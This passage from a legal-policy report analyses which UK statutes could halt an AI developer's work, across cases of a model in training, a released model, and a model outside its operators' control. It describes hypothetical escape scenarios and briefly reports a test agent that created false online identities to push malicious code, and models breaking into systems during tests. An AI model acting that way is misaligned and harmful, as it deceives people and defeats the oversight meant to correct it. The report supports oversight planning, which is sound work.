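Section 19 covers events and situations that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. The human welfare category is the most relevant to AI. An event threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or may cause at least one of eight harms: loss of life; illness or injury; homelessness; damage to property; or disruption of supplies (money, food, water, energy or fuel), communications, transport or health services.

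The list describes effects without specifying their cause. Harm from an AI system acting without human direction therefore qualifies as easily as harm from a flood, and a minister would not have to prove that anybody intended it. Terrorism would be much harder to apply, because its legal definition requires a political, religious, racial or ideological purpose. The event can also happen abroad, so a model that attacks British hospitals from servers in Virginia could create an emergency in the UK.

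Loss of control is not itself on the list of eight harms. A model copying itself to other machines or stealing government secrets would count only if it might lead to one of them. Ministers can extend the list by order, with the prior approval of both Houses of Parliament, but only by naming a supply, system, facility or service whose disruption will count. They could add cloud computing, for example, but not a developer's loss of control over a model.

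A released model (Case B) that was disabling ambulance dispatch would clearly qualify. So would an internal model outside its operators' control (Case C) if it could reach the internet and break into important systems, because the Act requires only that the situation "may cause" harm. The Act is much harder to apply to a model in training (Case A), mainly because of the conditions in section 21.

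### Who can act, and how close the danger must be

Under section 20, the King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal decision taken on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for an Order might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent it. The Prime Minister and every Secretary of State count as senior ministers, so the technology secretary could sign a halt order without a vote in Parliament. The regulations must open with a statement in which the minister describes the emergency and declares that the legal conditions are met and that the measures are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights.

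The current text of section 21 sets three conditions. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". The new rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate an aspect or effect of the emergency. The need for them must also be urgent.

In Case A, the minister and the developer would disagree about whether the damage itself has to be imminent. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that *threatens* damage, so the damage can be further off. A minister could argue that the training run is the threatening situation and has already begun, even if nobody would be hurt for months. The developer would reply that an unfinished model threatens nobody, because harm could follow only after somebody finished it, released it or lost control of it. If such a remote possibility were enough, ministers could declare an emergency over much ordinary research. A court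 would probably require a more immediate danger than the minister's argument does.

Officials might predict from the performance of earlier models that a training run due to finish in three months will produce a model able to design a dangerous virus. That forecast would probably not meet the Act's conditions, partly because three months is long enough for Parliament to pass a new law. The case for using emergency powers would be much stronger if tests on last week's checkpoint had already shown the ability and thieves were about to copy the weights. It would be stronger still if the unfinished model had begun breaking into hospital networks. An attack before release is quite possible, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

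Section 21 also deals with existing law, and it is more lenient than ministers have sometimes suggested. A minister can make emergency regulations even if another Act might work, as long as relying on that Act would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. A minister can also make them if finding out whether the other Act applies would risk serious delay. This last condition would be easy to meet in an AI emergency, because Parliament wrote most of the alternatives for company takeovers, telecoms and similar matters, and government lawyers could spend days arguing over whether one of them covers a training run.

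The minister only has to be "satisfied" that the conditions hold. *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK* (Moosavian, Walker and Blick, 2021) criticises the Act for not expressly requiring this belief to be reasonable, although judges can still review the regulations.

Even this lenient test is hard to meet in Case C, where the evidence is inside the company. Emergency regulations could force a developer to hand over its logs, but the minister must be satisfied that there is an emergency before making the regulations. If the developer keeps quiet and officials have only a rumour, Part 2 gives them no way to investigate.

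### What the regulations could order

Section 22 allows emergency regulations to do anything that an Act of Parliament or the royal prerogative could do. Its examples include most of the powers needed for a halt. Regulations can prohibit activities, requisition or confiscate property, authorise its destruction, change other legislation, and deploy the armed forces. They can also empower officials to give orders, including spoken ones, and require people to perform particular tasks, so a minister could compel an AI developer's engineers to help.

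The Act allows requisition "with or without compensation", whereas the French and Dutch laws require the state to pay. A minister would still be unwise to take a data centre's chips without paying, because regulations made under the Act must respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property.

Section 23 requires emergency regulations to be proportionate and to specify the parts of the UK where they apply. They cannot impose military service, ban strikes, change criminal procedure, or amend Part 2 or the Human Rights Act. They can create offences only for disobedience or obstruction, with a maximum of three months in prison or a level 5 fine. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, a level 5 fine is at most £5,000. In England and Wales it has been unlimited since 2015, but magistrates would impose it weeks or months after the offence.

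These penalties might not deter a company that had spent billions of pounds on a model. A minister could try to add a large civil penalty, since section 23 restricts only criminal offences, but a court might regard that as evading the limit. Physical enforcement would be more reliable. The regulations could authorise police and engineers to enter a building and disconnect the machines without the company's consent.

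For Case C, the regulations might contain the following:

1. The opening statement describes a model outside its operators' control that may disrupt hospitals and electricity supplies. It applies the regulations to the whole UK, because copies may be running anywhere.
2. "The model" includes its checkpoints, copies and modified versions.
3. The Secretary of State, or an official the Secretary of State names, may direct anyone in the UK who develops, stores, hosts, powers or connects the model. A direction may require them to stop running it, disconnect it, preserve its weights and logs, or provide information.
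4. Nobody may copy, move or restart the model without permission.
5. Police officers and authorised engineers may enter premises and disconnect or requisition equipment. Where possible, they must first arrange to keep hospitals and emergency services online.
6. Anyone who obeys a direction has a defence against claims for breach of contract.
7. Disobeying a direction or obstructing an official is an offence.
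8. A senior minister must appoint a coordinator for each English region and for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as section 24 requires.

The power to give directions matters most, because the minister may sign the regulations without knowing which machines the model is using. The defence for companies that obey would solve part of the problem the Nexperia case exposed, but only in British courts, so a cloud company could still be sued in Dongguan.

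In Case A, the third provision would forbid further training, and the fourth would stop engineers from resuming it elsewhere in the UK. In Case B, the minister could add a provision directing internet providers to block a foreign service. None of these provisions would switch off Google's data centres abroad, even if Google DeepMind's staff in London obeyed. Officials could draft most of the text in advance, leaving blanks for the company's name and a description of the danger.

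### Thirty days at a time

Under section 26, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most. Section 27 requires a minister to put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they then lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Regulations made on 1 March and presented on 2 March would expire at the end of 8 March if Parliament did not approve them, or 30 March if it did. Parliament can also cancel them or, unusually for a statutory instrument, amend them. If Parliament is away for more than five days, section 28 requires its recall.

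Unless the matter is urgent, ministers must consult the devolved governments about regulations that affect them, but failing to consult does not make the regulations invalid. These procedures therefore affect how long the first order lasts, but none of them delays it.

Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but a year-long halt would need thirteen sets. Each time, the minister would have to be satisfied that the need was urgent, and that claim would become less convincing the longer Parliament had had to pass an ordinary Act. Part 2 is therefore better suited to stopping a project for a few weeks while Parliament writes a longer-lasting law.

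Anything done under the regulations remains valid after they lapse. A developer could then switch a disconnected cluster back on, but it could not recover weights that officials had deleted unless it had another copy. Because the effect of deletion would outlast the 30 days, a minister would find it much harder to justify as proportionate than disconnection. Storing the weights securely would usually be easier to defend.

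### Why ministers have never used Part 2

The government did not use the Civil Contingencies Act for the COVID-19 pandemic, although the pandemic seemed to be the kind of emergency Parliament had in mind. It caused loss of life, illness and disruption of health services, all of which are listed in section 19. The government instead took a new law, the Coronavirus Act, through Parliament between 19 and 25 March 2020. On 26 March it imposed the lockdown in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and a UK Parliament committee later found that it had continued to rely on that Act.

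Ministers gave several reasons, which Moosavian and colleagues dispute. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, argued that the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency. The Act contains no such rule, and Part 1 requires public bodies to plan for emergencies they can foresee. If Rees-Mogg had been right, ministers could hardly use Part 2 for AI either, since experts have warned them about the dangers of AI for years.

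Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the Commons in November 2020 that the Civil Contingencies Act could be used only if no other law provided the necessary powers, and that the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 already did. He overstated the test in section 21, although the House of Lords Constitution Committee also saw that section as a significant barrier. His argument would matter less for AI because Britain has no equivalent of the 1984 Act for dangerous models.

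The government also called Part 2 a last resort for when there is no time to pass even a fast-tracked Act. The Coronavirus Act took seven days to pass. A minister could probably wait that long in Case A if the run had months left, but not in Case C if the model were spreading between machines.

Moosavian and colleagues suspect that ministers also wanted to avoid close oversight. Under the 1984 Act, ministers could make urgent regulations without Parliament's prior approval, and the regulations could last six months. By 16 November 2020 they had made 294 sets of pandemic regulations, and 41 of these took effect before ministers presented them to Parliament. There were also practical reasons. One witness told a parliamentary inquiry that some of the Coronavirus Act's measures would have been difficult to make under the 2004 Act, and that renewing them every month would have been even less workable.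 That objection is weaker for a halt order, which would need a few pages of rules rather than a furlough scheme for millions of workers.

Official guidance further discourages ministers from using Part 2. According to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, the Cabinet Office reserves it for the most serious category of emergency, such as a major natural disaster or an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The Act itself sets a much lower threshold, since serious damage in a single region is enough. An AI model that disabled ambulance dispatch across north-west England could meet the legal test, but officials following the guidance might hesitate. A government review in 2017 treated the fact that nobody had used Part 2 as a sign that planning under Part 1 and the safeguards in Part 2 were working.

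### Whether Britain lacks the powers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents* on 30 September 2025. The paper concludes that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", in a passage quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. *Preparing for AI security incidents* also describes safeguards as fragile if they depend on companies' voluntary commitments. It makes 34 proposals, many of them for a planned AI bill. These would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models in a crisis, and would require companies to report serious incidents.

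Tommy Shaffer Shane objected in TIME's *Preparing for an AI Emergency* to relying on laws that are 20 or 50 years old and were not written with AI in mind. Shaffer Shane feared that ministers would pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything" when they might need to act within hours.

The best case that the 2004 Act suffices comes from an article about the pandemic. In *Disdain of past legislation*, published in the Law Gazette, the academics Blick and Walker argued that the Act gave the government "all conceivable powers", with oversight to prevent their misuse. The Act's text largely supports them. Once an emergency exists, section 22 covers every crisis power the think tank wants, including restricting access to a model. The think tank's claim that the government lacks the necessary powers is therefore too strong, at least during an emergency.

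The think tank makes a stronger case about the period before an emergency. Part 2 does not require developers to report incidents, nor does it let officials inspect a suspicious model, so ministers might learn of the danger too late to use their very broad powers. They would also be using Part 2 for the first time, with weak criminal penalties to enforce it, against companies whose computers are often under foreign control.

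The government has not said publicly how it would use the Act against an AI model. When an MP asked about preparations for loss of control, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to research by the government's AI Security Institute and to a fund of up to £27 million for work on alignment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not name an emergency power in his answer. Narayan said the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has proposed a specific power to shut down data centres, telling a debate in June that "there is no big red button", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026). Section 22 would let ministers create such a power in an emergency, but they would not have it during the hours or days before they were willing to declare one.

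The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2026), a call for views that closed on 5 October, will inform a review of the Act in 2027. In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) called for updated resilience legislation, though its summary used medical supplies as the example, not AI. Wider powers to give orders would add little in an AI emergency. Ministers would gain more from a duty on developers to report dangerous incidents and a power to inspect their models before anyone has to decide whether an emergency exists.

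## The UK National Security and Investment Act

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, ministers can act on a suspected risk to national security, which is not defined in the Act, without waiting for an emergency. But they can act only if there is a trigger event, meaning that somebody gains control of a company or an asset, or plans to. A developer that trains a model with its own staff, existing owners and machines it has held for years causes no trigger event, so ministers have nothing to review under the Act, however dangerous the model may be.

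The Act largely does not cover Google DeepMind, the most important AI developer in Britain. Google bought the company in 2014, and the Act applies only to trigger events since 12 November 2020. Training another Gemini model is not a trigger event, because it does not change who owns the company.

### From trigger event to final order

A trigger event occurs when an acquisition takes a person's shares or votes in a company above 25%, above 50%, or to 75% or more. It also occurs when new voting rights let the person pass or block a class of shareholder resolution, or when the person becomes able to influence the company's policy materially. For an asset, it occurs when a person acquires a right or interest that lets them use the asset, or direct its use, more than they could before.

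Buyers must notify the government before they cross a share or vote threshold in a company that works in any of 17 listed areas in the UK, including AI. The current rules cover companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security, and a frontier developer would almost certainly do at least one of these. The UK government's consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), sets out plans to focus the AI category on companies that create or modify AI systems. The government also plans to add data centres run by third parties. These changes still needed secondary legislation in late September 2026, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

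A deal that requires notification is void if the buyer completes it without approval. The parties don't have to notify the government when a buyer purchases an asset, or a stake that brings only material influence, but they can do so voluntarily.

After accepting a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment. Ministers can also call in deals that nobody notified. To call in a deal, they must reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened or is planned, and that it may create a risk to national security. For a completed deal, they must do so within six months of learning about it and within five years of the event. The five-year limit does not apply to a deal that is void for lack of approval.

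The assessment lasts 30 working days. The minister can extend it by 45, and by longer if the acquirer agrees. The period pauses while the government waits for information it has formally demanded. During the assessment, the minister can make an interim order to keep things as they are until the decision. The minister must then either clear the deal or make a final order, which can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind it. A final order must be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the trigger event has created or would create a risk.

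These periods are maximums, so a minister could issue a call-in notice and an interim order on the same day, without a vote in Parliament. The minister could then make a final order after considering any representations.

Disobeying either kind of order carries up to five years in prison, compared with three months for breaking emergency regulations. Managers are also liable if they agreed to the offence or caused it by neglect. Instead of prosecuting, the minister can impose a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The minister can add up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover, again whichever is higher, for each day the company continues to disobey. An order can govern what a company does abroad if it is a UK company or carries on business in the UK.

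### Which deals would let ministers intervene

An investor who goes from 20% to 26% of a British AI developer in a funding round causes a trigger event and must notify the government first. An investor who goes from 30% to 45% probably does not, because there is no threshold between those figures. A new investor with only 10% might cause a trigger event if the deal includes a board seat and a real say over policy. Ministers would therefore get occasional chances to review start-ups, which raise money often, but not a subsidiary funded by the parent that already owns it.

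Even when there is a trigger event, the risk has to come from it. If a British pension fund bought 26% of a developer whose model could help somebody design a virus, the model would be no more dangerous than before, and would be just as dangerous if the fund sold its shares. Ministers could argue that the investment creates a risk by paying for the next training run. A court might accept this if the company had raised the money for that run, but ministers would be stretching a law about control of companies to cover their research.

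Model weights are easier to bring within the Act. Its definition of assets includes "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value", and it lists source code, algorithms and software as examples. Selling or licensing weights to another company would therefore normally be a trigger event. The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act, in July 2022, was a licence of vision-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Beijing company. WorldECR's *UK blocks Nexperia's acquisition* (2023) cites the case as a warning to investors in sensitive sectors. The only deal ministers blocked in 2025–26 also involved assets, which a Chinese-backed venture wanted to acquire from Versarien, a British graphene company.

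Publishing the weights for anyone to download (Case B) is harder to stop. The minister must give the call-in notice to the acquirer, and the assessment period starts only on the day the notice is given. Before publication, nobody knows who the acquirers will be. The minister could try treating the website that hosts the download as the acquirer, since it gains a right to copy and distribute the file. After publication, each company that downloads the weights arguably causes its own trigger event, but the government could hardly serve notices on thousands of them.

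Someone who steals the weights acquires no right to them, so the theft is not a trigger event. A model's escape from its operators' control (Case C) is not a trigger event either, because no other person has gained control of it. Ministers could use the Act only if they found a recent deal that had helped to cause the danger.

Ministers would have a better chance of finding a deal to review under the Act if the model were still in training (Case A). The Act covers land and movable property, so data centres and chips both count as assets, even abroad if the developer uses them in connection with activities in the UK. Buying chips or leasing a data centre gives the developer a right to use them, and renting chips from a cloud company may count as well. Few developers could start a frontier training run without having made such a deal in the past five years.

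Ministers might not hear about these deals, because notification is voluntary. However, the law firm Bristows reports that, after monitoring the market, ministers called in six deals in 2025–26 that nobody had notified.

Hearing about a deal early can also be a problem, because the minister's six months to call it in start that day, even if nobody yet knows of the danger. Suppose the minister learns in January that a developer has leased a data centre near London, and tests in September show that the model in training there can break into hospital networks. The minister is then about two months too late to call in the lease. If the developer had bought more chips in August, the minister could call in that purchase instead, but would have to explain how the new chips created the risk.

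### What an interim order could freeze

The minister can use an interim order only against "pre-emptive action", meaning anything that might prejudice the minister's work on the deal under review. The order can require people to do particular things or forbid them, appoint someone to supervise them, and make them keep its contents secret.

If a developer were about to license its weights to a foreign company, the minister could forbid the developer from handing them over or sharing the technical documents needed to run them. If the foreign company were buying the developer itself, the minister could stop the buyer from moving engineers or computers abroad during the assessment. The minister could also require the developer to preserve checkpoints and logs that might be relevant to the decision.

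Whether an interim order could lawfully stop research depends on how closely the research is tied to the deal. If an investor buys 26% of a developer that is halfway through a training run, the run does not prevent the minister from blocking or unwinding the investment later, so an order to stop the run would probably be unlawful.

The minister would have a stronger case if the deal under review supplied the chips for the run. The assessment can last 75 working days, or about 15 weeks, not counting pauses or any agreed extension. By then the model might be finished, making it pointless to forbid the developer to train it on those chips. The minister could therefore argue that continuing to train is pre-emptive action, which they can pause until the decision.

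The developer would reply, with some justification, that an interim order is meant to protect the minister's decision and that the model's danger should be considered when making the final order, which has a stricter test. A careful minister might use an interim order to pause the run for a few days while collecting evidence, then make a final order forbidding the developer to use the chips for that model. A final order has no maximum duration, so it could outlast the 30 days allowed for emergency regulations. But the minister would still have to show that the purchase had created the risk.

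Outsiders might not learn of such an interim order, because the UK government has to publish notice only of final orders, according to its *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022).

### How ministers have used the Act

Between April 2025 and March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It made nine final orders, down from 17 the year before. One blocked a deal and the other eight imposed conditions.

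Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) lists none of the nine orders under AI in its breakdown by sector. Five concerned advanced materials and three data infrastructure, with some deals counted in more than one sector. Ministers do examine AI deals, though, and AI was the fifth most common sector for call-ins in 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report on the UK national security*. They did not have to publish anything about the deals they called in and then cleared.

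Conditions imposed under the Act tend to control who obtains technology. The law firm Katten gives examples including information-security controls and restrictions on transferring intellectual property or data. An AI developer could comply with such conditions and continue training.

Ministers have rarely needed to act quickly under the Act. In 2025–26 the government took an average of 11 working days to accept a notification, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Travers Smith's figures show about 29 more working days before a call-in and then 69 before a final order, excluding pauses, for a total of around five months.

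The best-known case, over the Newport Wafer Fab chip plant in South Wales, took much longer. On 5 July 2021 Nexperia, the Chinese-owned company in which the Dutch government later intervened, raised its stake in the plant from 14% to 100%. The Act came into force on 4 January 2022 and gave ministers until early July to call in earlier deals that they already knew about. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, called in the Newport deal on 25 May. He extended the assessment in July, and the government delayed its decision again in September and October, as Silicon UK's *UK Government Blocks Newport Wafer Fab Acquisition, Citing National Security* reported.

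On 16 November 2022 a later business secretary, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the plant. This was the first time the government had used the Act to unwind a completed company takeover, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition of Welsh Wafers* (2022). The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) gives two reasons. The first is that Nexperia might restart work on compound semiconductors, a specialised kind of chip, and the know-how gained could undermine British capabilities. The second is that the site could give access to the expertise of other chip companies in South Wales, and those companies' links with the site might exclude them from future national security projects.

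Nexperia agreed in November 2023 to sell the plant to Vishay, an American chipmaker. The sale was completed in March 2024, 16 months after the order and 32 months after Nexperia took over. The published order required a sale but did not require the plant to stop production in the meantime. A similar order against the owner of an AI developer would change who owns the developer, but its engineers could continue the same training run throughout the sale.

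## Other UK laws that can stop an AI company's work

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model if its AI Security Institute saw a serious risk that the model would help users develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, the technology minister, replied on 14 January in a written answer on Parallel Parliament. He said the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use, and that laws for particular sectors gave it powers to act on serious risks. The only example he named was the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. He also mentioned legislation on chemical and biological incidents and the institute's work with AI laboratories, but he did not name a power to stop a release.

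Under procurement law, the developer would lose its government customers but could still sell to everyone else. Narayan's answer was incomplete, and several other laws allow an official, minister or judge to order a company to stop doing something. Unlike the National Security and Investment Act, they do not require a recent takeover or purchase. Parliament wrote these laws to deal with other dangers, such as industrial accidents and misuse of personal data.

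British courts do not let officials use a statutory power for a purpose outside the statute, which limits how officials can use these laws to stop AI work. In *Congreve v Home Office*, a case from the 1970s, the Home Secretary threatened to revoke the television licences of people who had bought them early to avoid a price rise. The law allowed him to revoke licences, but the Court of Appeal held that he could not use that power to extract more money. For the same reason, an inspector would be acting unlawfully if they closed a data centre over a trivial fire hazard because ministers feared the model inside it. If the hazard were serious enough to justify closure, the order would probably survive, even if ministers were glad to see the model stopped.

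### Health and safety notices

Under section 22 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an inspector can serve a prohibition notice on anyone who controls an activity that, in the inspector's opinion, involves or will involve a risk of serious personal injury. The inspector does not need approval from a minister or a court and does not have to show that the company has broken the law. *Served with a Prohibition Notice*, a guide by the law firm Gateley, explains that a notice usually takes effect immediately. The notice applies until the company deals with the risk. The company can appeal to an employment tribunal but must obey the notice in the meantime unless the tribunal suspends it. Disobeying the notice can lead to two years in prison.

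Section 3 of the Act also requires employers to run their businesses without exposing the public to avoidable risks. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under this section over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man, on the London Underground. AI developers are employers too, so the Act covers any of their research that could injure people.

These powers best fit Case C, the internal model outside its operators' control. If the model were interfering with hospital equipment, an inspector could order the data centre's operator to stop running the machines the model was using. Section 25 would also allow the inspector to seize an "article" that is causing imminent danger of serious injury, and make it harmless. A server is plainly an article, though Parliament presumably had in mind things like faulty gas cylinders.

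In Case A, where the model is still in training, the inspector would have to explain how unfinished weights could hurt anybody. The courts have interpreted "risk" in section 3 as a possibility of danger, so the inspector would not have to wait for an injury, but the courts exclude merely hypothetical risks. As with emergency regulations, tests on an existing checkpoint would be much stronger evidence than a forecast. If ministers were worried only about espionage or bank fraud, an inspector could not lawfully use the notice, because nobody would be at risk of serious injury.

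No inspector is publicly known to have served a prohibition notice on an AI developer because of what its model might do. The inspector might come from a local authority rather than the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, because section 18 lets ministers make local authorities responsible for some premises, and offices are usually among them. An officer from a London council would then have to decide whether Google DeepMind's research could injure people. The officer would need outside experts and would no doubt hesitate to stop a multibillion-pound project on their advice.

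### Data protection notices

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can serve an enforcement notice under section 149 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* if it is satisfied that an organisation has broken that law. The notice can ban all processing of personal data, which could interrupt a public chatbot or the training of a new model.

A company does not have to comply with an ordinary notice until the time for appealing has passed, normally 28 days, or, if it appeals, until the case ends. In urgent cases the ICO can remove both protections by giving its reasons in the notice, but it must still allow the company at least 24 hours. The company can then ask a court to cancel the notice's urgent status or extend the deadline. The court's decision on this is final under section 164 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, so the ICO could not appeal if it lost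 its quick halt.

Section 149 also limits the ICO to requirements that it considers appropriate for remedying the breach. As in the EU, a developer could therefore end a ban on training by removing the offending data and starting again. The ICO could not prolong the ban on the grounds that the model was also good at designing viruses. A developer doing pure research might gain time, since the ICO needs a court's permission before it serves a notice about data processed for academic purposes.

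In May 2022 the ICO issued an enforcement notice ordering Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to stop collecting British residents' photographs from the internet and to delete those it held. Clearview appealed, and a tribunal overturned the order in October 2023 because it thought the ICO had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. An urgent notice would have avoided the automatic suspension during the appeal, but the ICO would still have had difficulty enforcing it against a company with no British office.

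On 3 February 2026 the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into X and xAI over reports that people had used the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. It did not announce a ban like the one Italy's regulator had imposed on ChatGPT.

### Court orders under the Online Safety Act

The *Online Safety Act 2023* covers services where users share content, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it but needs a court order for its strongest powers, known as business disruption measures. Section 144 lets a court order companies that support a service to stop doing so. The Act's examples include payment companies, search engines and advertising networks, but its definition covers any service that "facilitates" the regulated one, which could plausibly include a cloud company that hosts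 a chatbot. If withdrawing support would not be enough to prevent significant harm, section 146 lets Ofcom ask the court to order companies such as internet providers to restrict access to the service.

Ofcom normally has to investigate, publish provisional findings and hear the company before it goes to court. But section 145 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets a judge make an interim order without notifying the company if a breach is likely and the potential harm is too serious for Ofcom to wait. The Act sets no minimum waiting period, so Ofcom could in principle obtain an order within a day or so. Ofcom would find it hard to use this power for a hidden motive, because it has to give the judge evidence of the likely breach and the risk to people in the UK.

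Cases A and C are outside the Act because the model has no public users. In Case B, the Act may not cover the released model either. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot interact with one another, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate X because illegal Grok images spread on its social network, but could not investigate xAI because the standalone Grok service created such images.

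The case against X has also been slow. Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January 2026 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on 14 October and had not issued provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X said it had introduced measures to address the problem within weeks of Ofcom's first contact, which may have made a court order harder to justify.

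Parliament has since given ministers a way to bring more chatbots under the Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) describes section 216A of the Act, which the Crime and Policing Act 2026 added. It lets ministers make regulations extending the rules to AI services to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit "priority offences", which include terrorism and fraud. If ministers did so, a chatbot that coached terrorists could face a blocking order. A model used only within the company that developed it would remain outside the Act, because section 216A concerns internet services.

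A court order might achieve little outside Britain, as a separate case shows. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the American provider of a suicide forum £950,000 and prepared to ask a court to block the site. The forum then improved its block on British visitors. Ofcom (2026) announced in July that it could therefore no longer show a continuing breach, and so could not apply for an order, even though the fine remained unpaid and people could still reach the site by disguising their location. Ofcom added that neither it nor the courts could use these measures to shut down a website globally. A foreign AI developer could likewise satisfy Ofcom by blocking British users.

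### Export controls

Under the Export Control Act 2002, companies need a licence to export certain military and "dual-use" (both civilian and military) technology, including electronically. The weights of a general-purpose model do not obviously match any entry on the control lists. But officials can also require a licence for unlisted technology by telling the exporter that it may be intended for use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a British developer were about to send weights to a company linked to a foreign weapons programme, officials could stop the transfer the same day by sending the developer a letter. Ignoring the letter could mean up to ten years in prison.

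The letter would not stop the developer from training the model or using it in Britain. Ministers would find it harder to stop the developer from publishing the weights, because section 8 of the Act protects the freedom to make information public and lets them restrict it only as far as necessary. A minister who used the power only to slow the developer down, with no concern about the foreign buyer, would be misusing it.

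American officials achieved much more with export controls in June 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, they issued a directive to Anthropic three days after it launched its Fable 5 model. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a member said that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to make Fable and the related Mythos model unavailable to non-US citizens, and the minister replying confirmed that both had become unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. American law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. British law has no general rule of this kind, so a similar British order would not stop Google DeepMind's foreign engineers from using a model in London.

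### Cutting off electricity or the network

If a developer refused to stop a model or had lost control of it, ministers could try to cut off its electricity. Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 allows the energy secretary to direct a licensed electricity company, after consulting it, to do or not do a particular thing. The direction must protect electricity installations or mitigate a civil emergency, which the Act defines as one that may disrupt electricity supplies. The minister could therefore direct the local network company to disconnect a data centre if a model there were attacking the grid, but not if it were attacking only banks.

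The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers restrict electricity use by order, but normally only to conserve energy. If the King in Council declares an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, ministers can also give directions to individual suppliers and users. During a severe shortage, they could easily justify cutting off AI training before hospitals, but they could not falsely claim a shortage to stop a dangerous model when electricity was plentiful.

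Even a lawful disconnection might not shut down a data centre immediately, because data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators that can run them for hours or days. To prevent this, the order would also have to cover the generators, but section 96 applies to electricity companies rather than their customers.

Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a telecoms provider's right to supply particular networks or services, if the minister reasonably believes this is necessary to protect public safety or national security. A narrowly drafted suspension might cut a data centre off from the internet and so stop an out-of-control model from spreading or attacking other systems. However, the model would keep running inside the building, and other customers using the same connection would lose service. The Cyber Security and Resilience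 Bill would let ministers give directions to data centres themselves.

### What the AI Security Institute can do

The AI Security Institute, part of Narayan's department, researches the risks of advanced AI. It can test a model before release if the developer agrees, and advise on how to fix any problems. By July 2026 it was receiving early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). But it cannot demand access, enter a company's premises or make a developer postpone a launch.

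The institute tested Mythos and Fable before their release. A peer told the Lords in June that the institute had found ways around their safeguards, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. When the minister was asked for a legal power to delay such launches, he or she said the government had advised companies on protecting themselves and would continue to rely on the regulators for each sector.

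The institute's own tests can also go wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eWeek. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 created false online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It can end its own tests, but it has no power to make Anthropic or OpenAI stop using the same models.

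An alarming result would not automatically trigger action elsewhere in government either. Narayan's department does not set the thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, a combination of the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence does. Officials in those departments would still need a legal power to act on the result.

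The institute could give its evidence to a regulator that can stop a company's work. A health and safety inspector, for example, could use the institute's test results to justify a prohibition notice. If that happened often, developers might stop offering their models for testing, and the government would lose its best source of early warnings. A legal duty to cooperate would prevent this. In March 2025, when an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, the government promised to consult on legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation might eventually be part of the government's approach. In October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

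## The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the proposed shutdown power

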